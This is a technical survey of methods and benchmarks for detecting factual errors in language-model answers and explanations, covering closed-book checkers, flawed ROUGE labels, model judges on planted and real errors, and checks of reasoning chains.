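GPT-4.1 did better from memory than the small models did with search. It beat INTRA by about 0.11, while INTRA beat simply asking the same small model by about 0.01. For anyone free to choose the checker, a model that knows more is likely to help far more than a better method of getting verdicts from a small one. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models may well do better.

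On X-Fact, GPT-4.1 scored only 0.628, about 0.10 below the small models with search, so a stronger model's memory is not a replacement for evidence. It reached 0.995 on Cities, but that test is too easy to measure how well it detects errors about obscure facts. The study did not give GPT-4.1 a search engine, so it doesn't show how much search would add to a strong model.

Some errors may persist however large the model is. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* studies errors caused by misleading patterns in training data, such as a link between surnames and nationalities. It finds that models make these errors confidently, that larger models still make them, and that current detectors miss them. In a scientific explanation, a model might put a drug in the wrong class because the drug's name resembles others in that class, and a larger model that had learned the same pattern would accept the claim.

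### Rare entities and unfamiliar datasets

A corpus is most likely to lack facts about obscure subjects. Using Llama as the checker, Vazhentsev and colleagues split the PopQA claims into five groups by the popularity of the entity. INTRA had the highest AUROC in every group, each time by a statistically significant margin. Asking the model did best relative to the other methods on the rarest entities. Sequence probability did poorly on these and improved as the entities became more popular, presumably because a model assigns low probability to any statement about an unfamiliar name, true or false.

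These results again come from the dataset that INTRA was trained on. INTRA compared less favourably with other methods on WildHallucinations, which also covers obscure subjects. With Llama, INTRA scored 0.735, while asking the model scored 0.738 and UHead, a detector trained on claims from long answers, scored 0.742. With Ministral, INTRA scored 0.693, below plain sequence probability at 0.722.

GPT-4.1 scored 0.818 on the same claims, but its AUC-PR was only 0.49. Averaged over all levels of recall, about half of its flags would be false alarms. Some of these may be labeling errors, because Llama-3.1-70B produced the labels with a FActScore-style method, which can mark true claims as unsupported.

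Performance on one unfamiliar dataset is a poor predictor of performance on another. The mass-mean probe classifies claims using the difference between the average hidden states of true and false claims. With Llama, it scored 0.999 on Cities, a dataset its inventors introduced with it, but 0.574 on the UHead claims and 0.563 on WildHallucinations. Vazhentsev and colleagues suspect that researchers have used the older datasets so often that they have tuned their methods to them.

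Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that every method they analysed performed close to random on unfamiliar data. INTRA averaged about 0.72 on unfamiliar datasets, but easy template datasets raised that average. It scored between 0.558 and 0.667 on AVeriTeC, depending on the model, and between 0.571 and 0.587 on X-Fact. These lower scores are probably a safer guide to how a checker for scientific explanations would perform, because it would face unfamiliar claims that don't follow templates.

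On the WildHallucinations claims, neither INTRA nor asking the model got worse towards the end of an answer, and the share of false claims did not rise steadily there. INTRA did better at most positions in answers with up to 6 claims, but asking the model usually did better in answers with 7 to 12. There were too few longer answers to compare the two methods reliably, and a full explanation can easily contain more than 12 claims.

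### Labels that mistook long answers for wrong ones

A fair comparison also needs correct labels. Many papers on detectors have labelled answers using ROUGE, a measure of word overlap designed for grading summaries. The usual version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and in a reference answer. It divides the length of this sequence by the length of each text and combines the two fractions into a score from 0 to 1. A common rule is to label any answer that scores below 0.3 a hallucination.

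*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) shows how this goes wrong. When asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference answer was "1813". Only one of the reply's 12 words matches, so it scores 2 × 1 ÷ (12 + 1) ≈ 0.15, and a good answer counts as a hallucination. No reply of six or more words can pass when the reference is a single word. But the wrong answer "23 episodes" passes with a score of 0.5 when the reference is "24 episodes".

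The team compared ROUGE with a model judge, GPT-4o mini, which sees the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. This is an easier job than closed-book checking, because the judge only has to decide whether two answers agree. Three people then labelled 200 answers by Mistral-7B to questions from Natural Questions. The published rates fit the following counts:

| | ROUGE | GPT-4o mini |
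|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged, out of 70 | 67 | 67 |
| Correct answers flagged, out of 130 | 100 | 24 |
| Precision | 0.401 | 0.736 |
| Recall | 0.957 | 0.957 |

Both caught nearly all the wrong answers, but 60% of the answers that ROUGE flagged were correct. The sample makes ROUGE look worse than it would on ordinary answers, because the team deliberately included many on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. Even in the full set, when Mistral answered these questions without seeing any examples of short answers, ROUGE rated 7.8% of its answers as correct and the judge rated 39.0% as correct, so the two must have disagreed on at least 31% of them.

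Janiak and colleagues then re-scored existing detectors against the judge's labels. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three sets of questions: Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD without its passages. The table gives average AUROCs when the models were given no examples. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model that generated an answer assigns to its words, and EigenScore measures how much the hidden states of ten sampled answers differ.

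| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

Most of the problem comes from answer length, as the last row shows. Under ROUGE labels, counting the tokens in an answer beat all three detectors on both models, because ROUGE marks long answers as wrong. A detector that gives higher scores to longer answers therefore looks more accurate than it is. EigenScore had a correlation of 0.83 with answer length for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and it lost much of its apparent accuracy once the labels improved. Semantic entropy had weaker correlations, 0.44 and 0.63, and lost less accuracy.

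The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% drop in AUROC for perplexity with Mistral on Natural Questions. The score fell from 0.852 to 0.584, which is a 31% drop from the original score. The team got 45.9% by dividing the difference by the lower score. This was the largest drop among the detectors from earlier work. Perplexity and semantic entropy both improved slightly with Llama.

Much of the gap closed when the prompt included five examples of short answers. With these examples, EigenScore's average with Llama was 0.761 under ROUGE labels and 0.747 under the judge's. Older results based on ROUGE are therefore most doubtful where models answered in full sentences, as they do in explanations.

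### Answer length as a detector

Length remained informative after the labels improved, because wrong answers tended to be longer and to vary more in length. Janiak and colleagues tested three measures: the length of one answer, the average length of ten sampled answers, and the standard deviation of those ten lengths. With short-answer examples in the prompt and the judge's labels, the average AUROCs were:

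| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length of ten answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

The best length measure beat EigenScore on both models and came within about 0.02 of semantic entropy. Without the examples, semantic entropy led by 0.08 with Llama and 0.07 with Mistral. So length does as well as some elaborate detectors, but semantic entropy measures something beyond length. A correlation with length doesn't by itself make a detector flawed, because if wrong answers are longer, even a perfect detector will tend to give longer answers higher scores.

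Length is much less useful for detecting errors in explanations. The prompts here asked for the briefest possible answer, so a long reply often meant that the model was hedging or adding unrequested details. Explanations are supposed to be long, and the length of the whole text gives every claim in it the same score. Length is more useful as a baseline that any new detector for explanations should at least beat. The detectors that Agnimo and colleagues tested on one faithfulness task did not beat a word count.

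### The same detectors on other kinds of task

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to 16 detectors and 17 datasets, which include summaries, mathematics, code and calls to software tools. It tested all the detectors on two Llama and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Every detector scored the same responses, and those that needed resampling used the same five extra samples.

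The table gives the AUROCs of seven detectors, averaged over the four models. The science column shows results on TheoremQA, a set of problems that require a theorem from mathematics or science. Stated confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that the model gives for its own answer. In self-evaluation, the model grades its answer as correct or incorrect. MIND, like SAPLMA, is a small neural network that reads hidden states.

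| Detector | Question answering | Summaries | Mathematics | Science problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Perplexity | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| SAPLMA | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| MIND | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

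The two probes do best overall, and their advantage is largest on the science problems. But Li and colleagues trained them separately for each dataset, using 60% of its labelled responses. The original version of MIND did not need such labels. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested mostly on others, and in those tests SAPLMA scored slightly below sequence probability (0.680 against 0.688). A probe therefore looks like a good choice for someone who has labelled examples of the same kind of explanation, but a doubtful one without them.

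Access to hidden states did not guarantee accuracy. With Llama-3.2-3B, MIND averaged 0.75 over all the datasets, and perplexity, which needs only token probabilities, averaged 0.66. CCS, a probe that looks for a direction in the hidden states that separates a statement from its opposite, averaged 0.57. On summaries, where a detector has to judge faithfulness to a document, the best method, a probe called PRISM, averaged only 0.66.

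SelfCheckGPT scored 0.53 on the science problems, which is close to guessing. It also did poorly on competition mathematics in *SelfCheck-Eval*, but it reached 0.72 on the simpler mathematics problems in this comparison. Those are mostly school-level word problems, where two correct solutions are more likely to share their steps.

Li and colleagues found that stated confidence was one of the weakest methods, which seems to contradict Vazhentsev and colleagues' finding that asking a model for a verdict was one of the strongest. Differences between the prompts could explain this. Li and colleagues asked the model only for a number about a whole answer it had just written. Vazhentsev and colleagues gave the model ten examples and asked it for a short explanation before it judged a single claim. Self-evaluation, which lets the model write some reasoning before its grade, did better than stated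 confidence on all four kinds of task in the table.

Semantic entropy's score can change substantially with the test setup. With Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.71 in OpenHalDet and 0.83 in *The Illusion of Progress*. Li and colleagues used five samples instead of ten and replaced the usual entailment model because of a software problem. The two papers' prompts also differed, so it is unclear which difference mattered most. Differences of a few hundredths between detectors in any of these tables deserve little weight.

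OpenHalDet's lower scores are especially hard to interpret. Li and colleagues decide whether a high or low score means "hallucination" by checking which direction works better on the test set, and they report no AUROC below 0.5. A detector that ranked errors the wrong way round, with an AUROC of 0.44, would therefore appear to score 0.56. Some test sets are also tiny. One coding set has 33 test responses, and the 95% confidence interval for SelfCheckGPT's score on it runs from 0.31 to 0.76.

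The labels are the third difficulty. GPT-4o mini labelled every response by comparing it with a reference answer, even for code, which could have been tested by running it. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), which studies answers based on supplied documents, finds that noisy labels make detectors perform worse and that a basic model judge is competitive with popular specialised detectors.

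Li and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on the larger Llama-3.3-70B, using seven of the datasets. MIND averaged 0.80, self-evaluation 0.74 and semantic entropy 0.62, the same order as for the smaller models on most tasks.

The methods differ more clearly in running time than in accuracy. With Llama-3.2-3B, scoring 100 responses took about 5 seconds with perplexity and about 440 with semantic entropy or SelfCheckGPT, which generate five more responses for each one they score. The gap would be larger for explanations, since each extra sample is another full explanation. All these detectors also give one score to the whole response, so a user warned about the nerve passage would still have to find the wrong word.

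## Model judges and planted errors in science answers

Unlike most of these detectors, a model judge can mark specific words as wrong. In the nerve passage, it could flag "into" and suggest "out of". Researchers have tested judges on errors that models made and on errors planted in correct text, and a judge can score much better on one kind than on the other.

### Asking a model about its own answer

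In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models judge their own answers. They repeated the question, presented the model's earlier reply as a proposed answer, and asked whether it was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". They tested models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, word prediction, mathematics problems and code.

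Answers to which the largest model gave a P(True) above 0.5 were correct far more often than its answers overall, and this gap grew with model size. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 0.5 for most answers and poorly predicted how often they were right. Showing the model five of its own answers to the same question improved its judgment of short answers, but helped less with code and worked solutions.

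Kadavath and colleagues also found that models had more trouble judging their own answers than options written by people. A model tends to write answers it would rate as plausible, so its wrong answers may be near its decision boundary between true and false. Answers from smaller models were easier to judge, whatever the judge's size. A judge may therefore catch an error planted in someone else's text more easily than one it would have made itself.

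### Errors that models made themselves

*Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReaLMistake, a test built from 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. The models had written mathematics problems to a specification, checked claims against supplied evidence, and answered factual questions, some of which contained a false detail that the models were supposed to notice. Fourteen faculty members and graduate students spent about 90 hours labelling the responses. Twelve models then judged whether each response contained an error.

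The factual questions come closest to closed-book checking. GPT-4 made an error in 62% of its 140 responses to them. These are the results for three of the judges, and for human experts on a sample of 35 responses:

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 65% | 79% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 75% | 26% |
| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 88% | 13% |
| Human experts | 95% | 86% |

Flagging responses at random would give a precision of 62%, so Llama 2's flags carried almost no information. GPT-4's flags were usually right, but it missed seven of every eight errors. Across the twelve judges, stronger models had higher precision and lower recall. Listing the "error" option first raised recall on average but made little difference to the strong models. Sampling a judge five times, taking a majority vote of three models, and spelling out the steps of the check each failed to improve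 results consistently.

Kamoi and colleagues also read the explanations that five of the judges gave for their verdicts. The open models often gave faulty reasons for correct verdicts. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus gave better explanations but still made mistakes, especially on the mathematics problems. A judge could correctly report an error in the nerve passage but blame the sentence about sodium channels, which is true. A yes-or-no test would count this as a success, but a reader who followed the explanation would change that sentence and leave the error in place.

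### From "your DNA" to "your RNA"

*ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025) tests separately whether a judge can detect that an answer contains an error, locate the error and correct it. The test answers began as highly rated posts of 500 to 1,000 characters from r/AskScience, a strictly moderated science forum on Reddit. Google's Gemma-2-27B then altered each answer by negating a sentence or swapping a term for a false one. Annotators kept an altered answer only if it was coherent, it contradicted the scientific consensus and the change was marked precisely. In the final batch, 58% of the negations and 57% of the swaps passed. The finished set has 1,001 answers, 527 with a negation and 474 with a swap.

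In the paper's main example, "your DNA" becomes "your RNA" in an answer that involves DNA replication. The judge faces three tasks.

The judge reads a question with one answer, either the original or an altered version, and decides whether everything in the answer is correct. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Gemma-3-27B was the most accurate, at 71%. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B were both right 67% of the time, but Llama flagged more answers as wrong. It flagged 90% of the altered answers, compared with 66% for GPT-4o. Their accuracy implies that Llama also flagged about 56% of the originals, and GPT-4o about a third.

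In the locating task, the judge is told that the answer contains a false term and has to copy it out. Its guess counts as correct if the characters it shares with the marked text make up at least half of all the characters covered by either. GPT-4o located 47% of the swapped terms and 66% of the negations, though for negations it only had to pick out a whole sentence, which leaves far fewer candidates. The rule is also strict about boundaries. If the marked text is "your RNA", a judge that returns "RNA" has matched only three of eight characters and fails, even though it found the false term.

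In the correction task, a blank replaces the swapped term, and the model must supply the original. Only an exact match counts, so "DNA" would fail if the original was "your DNA". GPT-4o succeeded in 28% of cases. For Gemma-3-27B, the paper gives 24% in its table and 44% in its text. Wang and colleagues left negations out of this task because models reversed them almost perfectly.

### Where the wrong guesses point

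Wang and colleagues sorted 5,826 wrong guesses from the locating task and found that 61% had nothing to do with the actual error. Strict scoring of the error's boundaries can't explain most of the wrong guesses, because 90.6% of them shared no characters with the marked text. The researchers attribute them to "salient distractors", prominent terms that attract the model's attention. But only about 21% of the wrong guesses were technical terms and names, while 35% were generic phrases. The figures show that the models often pointed to the wrong place, but they are weaker evidence that prominent terms were the reason.

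The 61% is also a share of guesses, not of answers. Nine models each examined 474 swaps, giving 4,266 replies, so some replies must have listed several terms. A judge that named the right term along with four others would add four wrong guesses to the total. Some guesses may have identified real mistakes by the Reddit authors, since a high rating doesn't guarantee that every detail is right.

A correct location can also be misleading, because a model may find the relevant sentence without being able to tell whether it is wrong. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of medical notes, one with an error and one without. Many models called both notes erroneous. On one dataset, when models did this, they cited the relevant sentence in both notes an average of 38% of the time. ReFACT could include the same check, because it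 has the original of every altered answer.

### Choosing between two answers

In another version of the judging task, the model sees the original and the altered answer together and has to pick the correct one. Wang and colleagues conclude that this is harder than judging one answer, mainly because F1 fell. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR ÷ (P + R). Accuracy does not always fall with it:

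| Judge | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, two answers | F1, one answer | F1, two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

Gemma-3-12B was more accurate on pairs than on single answers, but its F1 was lower. The two F1 columns probably measure different things. F1 for single answers covers only the altered ones, while F1 for pairs looks like an average over the possible choices. Gemma-3-12B's pair F1 of 0.48 is about two-thirds of its pair accuracy, which is what an average over three categories would give if one, such as replies that chose neither answer, scored zero.

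A preference for one position could also explain GPT-4o's low F1. Suppose answer A is correct in half of the pairs, and a judge picks A in 97% of those pairs and in 78% of the others. Its accuracy, average precision, average recall and average F1 would be about 0.60, 0.72, 0.60 and 0.53, close to GPT-4o's published figures of 0.60, 0.73, 0.59 and 0.53. GPT-4o therefore probably chose the same position nearly nine times in ten, although these averages can't prove it. Judging each pair in both orders would reveal such a bias. The result is a good reason not to rely on a single side-by-side comparison, but it doesn't show that comparing answers is inherently harder.

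### Reasoning, scale and newer models

Wang and colleagues report that chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning first, did not help. Adding worked examples with reasoning lowered Gemma-3-27B's score from 0.71 to 0.64 and left Llama-3.3-70B's almost unchanged at about 0.65. But the basic prompt already included an instruction to analyse the answer step by step, so the experiment mostly measured the effect of the examples. Also, none of the models tested had been trained to reason at length before replying.

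The paper's results only weakly support its claim that scale does not solve the problem. As the Gemma-3 models grew from 1 to 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, their accuracy on single answers rose from 0.51 to 0.58, 0.65 and 0.71. The share of swapped terms they located rose from 10% to 46%, though it stopped improving at 12 billion. The paper bases its claim largely on the share of wrong guesses that were unrelated to the error, which fell only from 67% for the 1-billion-parameter models to 61% at 70 billion. That share would stay the same even if a model made half as many wrong guesses of every kind.

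Llama-3.3-70B located only 13% of the swapped terms, which seems to support the claim, but part of this low score comes from where it drew the boundaries. Its average overlap with the marked text was 0.24. Even if the 13% were perfect matches, at least another 22% of its replies must have overlapped the error without reaching the threshold of 0.5.

The largest open model in ReFACT has 70 billion parameters, and its only commercial models are GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. A similar test, *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), includes stronger models. Qiu, Liu and colleagues planted errors in Wikipedia passages and answers to factual questions, and asked 14 models to detect, locate and correct them. A judge could also reply "uncertain", which counted as half right. The table shows results for English text. The first three columns are calculated from the published accuracy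 and the rate of "uncertain" replies. The F1 column measures how well the judge located the errors and penalizes false flags on correct text. The last column is the share of located errors that the judge also corrected.

| Judge | Right | Uncertain | Wrong | Locating (F1) | Correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6% | 16.6% | 6.8% | 73.0 | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.9% | 8.5% | 23.7% | 47.0 | 64.6% |
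| GPT-5.4 | 63.5% | 15.8% | 20.8% | 42.9 | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 48.2% | 27.1% | 24.7% | 28.3 | 39.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55.7% | 15.6% | 28.7% | 25.3 | 40.5% |

Both studies tested Llama-3.3-70B, so their results can be roughly compared. Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than Llama here, so the low scores in ReFACT don't show the limit of current models. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3-235B has more than three times as many parameters as Llama but was only slightly better at locating errors. Being new isn't enough either, as GPT-5.4's score shows.

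Letting the models think before answering also improved both locating and correcting errors in this test, on average across five Qwen3 models. Giving them web search results generally helped more, which suggests that missing knowledge was a larger obstacle than careless reading. However, the passages are mostly encyclopedic, and each can contain several planted errors. Finding a wrong date in such a passage is different from finding the one false step in a mechanism.

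### How planted errors differ from real ones

Kamoi and colleagues argue that artificial mistakes cannot test error detection under realistic conditions. One reason is that a planted error sits in an otherwise correct text, which may reveal it. In an answer about DNA replication, a single "RNA" may clash with the surrounding text. But a model that misunderstands a mechanism can write a whole paragraph consistent with its misunderstanding. The judge may also have seen the original Reddit answer in training, which would make the altered wording look unfamiliar.

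ReFACT also has a narrower range of errors, containing only negations and swapped terms. It doesn't include errors like crediting the sodium–potassium pump with the drop in voltage, or extending a result from older men to all adults. However, its errors may be harder to detect than typical ones, since annotators discarded over 40% of the alterations in the final batch and kept the plausible ones.

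*DetailVerifyBench* (2026) measured the difference directly, though for descriptions of images. Gemini 3 Pro located planted errors with an F1 of 0.64 but real ones with only 0.10. For GPT-5.4, the scores were 0.45 and 0.07. The models ranked in nearly the same order on both kinds of error. Similarly, Qiu and colleagues found that accuracy on planted errors in English text correlated at 0.95 with accuracy on natural ones across 14 models. A test with planted errors can therefore be good for choosing a judge but still greatly overstate how many real errors that judge will find.

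A model trained on planted errors can also detect real ones, but with many false alarms. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on errors inserted into scientific peer reviews, then tested it on 1,161 real reviews, 20 of which contained a genuine error by the reviewer. The model found all 20 but wrongly flagged 22.1% of the others, or about 252 reviews, so only about 7% of its flags were right. Changing the model that inserted the errors barely affected the detectors' scores, so they had probably not just learned one model's writing habits. Wang and colleagues did not check for this, although in their test a Gemma model wrote the false terms and another Gemma model was best at judging single answers.

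### What 73% agreement says about the ceiling

Three annotators independently reviewed 100 of the altered answers in ReFACT, and pairs of them agreed 73% of the time. They were deciding whether each answer was coherent, false and precisely marked, so they could agree that an answer was false but disagree about the marking. The 73% is therefore not an upper limit on a judge's accuracy.

By a rough calculation, these disagreements could lower a perfect judge's score on single answers to about 94%. If each annotator independently makes the right decision with probability q, two of them agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Setting this to 0.73 gives a q of about 0.84. With 57% of alterations accepted, about 11% of the accepted ones would then fail the criteria if a single annotator had decided each case. The 94% figure assumes that all of these failures are true statements. Wang and colleagues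 describe a consensus procedure among three annotators, which should raise the figure. GPT-4o's 67% was therefore well below the score a perfect judge would get, although the paper gives no human score for comparison.

The highest achievable score is probably lower for locating errors. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) analysed a set of model-written texts in which several people had marked the same errors. On the overlap measure that ReFACT uses, one person's marks scored an average of only 0.56 against the text that most of the others had marked. Many careful human answers would therefore score below 0.5. Planted errors have a recorded start and end, but a judge still has to guess whether a word such as "your" is part of the error.

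### Judging by the same model or another one

ReaLMistake can be used to test whether models overlook their own errors more than those of other models. On the factual questions, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 caught 11.5% of the errors in its own responses and 45.2% of those in Llama 2's. Claude 3 Opus, which had written neither set, caught 26.4% of GPT-4's errors and 13.3% of Llama 2's, so GPT-4's errors were not harder for every judge to catch. This pattern did not appear on the mathematics problems, where both judges did better on Llama 2's responses by similar amounts.

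*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this more carefully with questions about medical images. Six models judged their own wrong answers and one another's. After allowing for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, all six were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves.

A judge from another developer can avoid some of these blind spots. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), panels of different models chose among a model's candidate answers to mathematics problems. With 12 candidates per problem from the AIME 2024 competition, the panel's choice was right 20 percentage points more often than the model's own most common answer. A single model acting as judge barely improved the choice or made it worse. These problems have short final answers, so agreement between models is much easier to establish than it would be for explanations.

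Knowledge seems to matter more than independence when a judge checks facts, since GPT-4.1 did much better than small models in closed-book checking. Judges from different developers can also make the same mistakes. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Qwen judge and a Gemma judge gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims that both got wrong.

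## Checking the reasoning inside a rationale

A judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, as Kamoi and colleagues saw in several open models. Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *FACTPICO*, also found that models often gave flawed reasons for their ratings of medical summaries. A rationale, meaning an explanation that a model gives for its own answer, therefore needs a check of its own. Take the question of whether potassium ions enter or leave a nerve cell as its voltage falls. They leave. A model's answer can be right or wrong, and the statements it offers in support can be true or false:

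| | True statements | A false statement |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Potassium is more concentrated inside the cell, and ions drift towards the lower concentration, so it leaves. | The sodium–potassium pump expels potassium, so it leaves. |
| **Wrong answer** | Potassium is more concentrated inside the cell, and ions drift towards the lower concentration, so it enters. | Potassium is more concentrated outside the cell, and ions drift towards the lower concentration, so it enters. |

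A wrong answer means the rationale contains a false statement or an invalid inference, because true statements and valid inferences cannot lead to a false conclusion. In the lower left cell, the statements are true but the final inference is backwards. A right answer does not guarantee that the rationale is free of errors. The response's claim that the pump expels potassium is false, since the pump brings potassium into the cell, but the conclusion follows from that claim. A program that compares final answers with an answer key would pass it, even though the response would leave a student with a false belief about the pump.

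A model may also recall an answer regardless of the reasoning it writes. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) looks at solutions in which a failing derivation suddenly jumps to the correct result. When the model had to give only a final answer, the correct one was among its most likely candidates for 83% of these problems, compared with 63% of problems where other kinds of flawed reasoning had led to a correct answer.

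*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) covers 10,734 reasoning traces from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of the correct answers came with reasoning that fell below the paper's quality threshold. These percentages depend on where the threshold is set, and current models are much stronger than the three tested.

### Bad rationales as a warning of wrong answers

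Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, measured how often a bad rationale accompanies a wrong answer, using 250 test questions from each of three datasets. The first consists of invented facts about who knows whom. The second is a version of HotpotQA that mixes two relevant paragraphs with two misleading ones. In the third, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

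Ye and Durrett called a rationale factual if it agreed with the supplied text, whether or not the text was true, and consistent if the answer followed from the rationale. They labelled the rationales for the synthetic dataset with simple rules and the others by hand. In one rationale, InstructGPT correctly gave George Atzerodt's birth year as 1835 and Andrew Johnson's as 1808, but then named Atzerodt as the older man, so the rationale was factual but inconsistent. In another, it wrote that a manga series had 64 volumes, instead of the 24 in the text, and answered "64", so the rationale was consistent but not factual.

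The published percentages for HotpotQA, where InstructGPT wrote its rationale before its answer, imply these counts:

| | Factual rationale | Non-factual rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 152 | 3 |
| Wrong answer | 47 | 48 |

Of the 51 non-factual rationales, 48 came with a wrong answer, so a non-factual rationale was a strong warning. But even a perfect check for such rationales would have missed about half of the 95 wrong answers. Inconsistency was a weaker signal and would have caught only 19 of the 95.

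Ye and Durrett then automated the check. On the invented dataset, a program accepted a rationale only if both of its sentences appeared in the text. Choosing the first of InstructGPT's five most likely answers that had an accepted rationale raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. For the other datasets, they scored a rationale by how many of its words also occurred in the text. They combined this score with the model's probabilities, using a small set of labelled answers to set the weights. On the sentence-pair task, accuracy rose to 68.5%, compared with 65.4% when they adjusted the probabilities without the overlap score.

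Word overlap is a crude test, since "Potassium ions flow into the cell" shares five of its six words with "Potassium ions flow out of the cell." The whole approach also needs a supplied text. When a model explains a nerve impulse from memory, a program can compare the rationale only with other output, such as the model's other answers to the same question.

### Comparing chains of reasoning

*Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) introduces RACE, a method for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. RACE samples several responses and checks the consistency of both the answers and the reasoning. In one example, three of four sampled answers mention New York City, but the chains of thought behind them differ and contain unsupported claims. Comparing only the answers would make the model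 look reliable.

RACE uses a small model to reduce each chain to the steps that the answer needs. It then adds four scores, where a higher total means more suspicion:

- **Reasoning consistency:** how strongly the other chains contradict each step of the main one, with more weight on steps that matter to the answer.
- **Answer uncertainty:** how widely the sampled answers spread, using a variant of semantic entropy.
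- **Alignment:** how poorly the main chain predicts the sampled answers.
- **Coherence:** the share of names and other entities in the full chain that the reduced chain leaves out, which may indicate abandoned ideas.

Across six reasoning models and four sets of questions, RACE had the highest AUROC in 23 of 24 comparisons, though the gains were often modest. For example, with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on HotpotQA, RACE scored 0.776, compared with 0.747 for the best method that used only answers.

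Wang and colleagues labelled each response by whether its final answer matched a reference, so they tested whether reasoning helps predict a wrong answer. A response with a false rationale but a right answer counted as correct, so flagging it would have lowered the score.

### Replacing or deleting the final answer

A detector might also score well on this kind of test while ignoring most of the reasoning. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) introduces two ways to check for this. Suppose the reasoning in a response is that potassium is more concentrated outside the cell, and the last line is "Final Answer: it enters". FORCE replaces the last line with the correct answer in a standard format, and REMOVE deletes the line. Neither changes the reasoning, and the response keeps its original label of "wrong".

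FORCE makes all the final answers identical, so a detector that compares them loses its evidence. A detector that relies on the reasoning still has nearly the same evidence as before, so it should still rank this response as more suspicious than those that were originally right.

The team tested eight detectors on ten responses per question from each of five models: Gemma-3-27B, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3-70B, Nemotron-30B and Amazon Nova Pro. The four benchmarks cover tracking objects that change hands, graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and causal claims about the environment and climate. The table shows published AUROCs averaged over all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning.

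| Detector | FORCE | REMOVE |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition of the answer | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Semantic entropy, rescaled | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Semantic embedding uncertainty | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| RACE | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Contradiction, by entailment model | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| BERTScore, a word-by-word similarity | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| TRACT | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Exact repetition and semantic entropy scored exactly 0.50 under FORCE in every combination. Methods that compare answers cannot avoid this score, and it is not evidence against using them to predict whether an answer is wrong.

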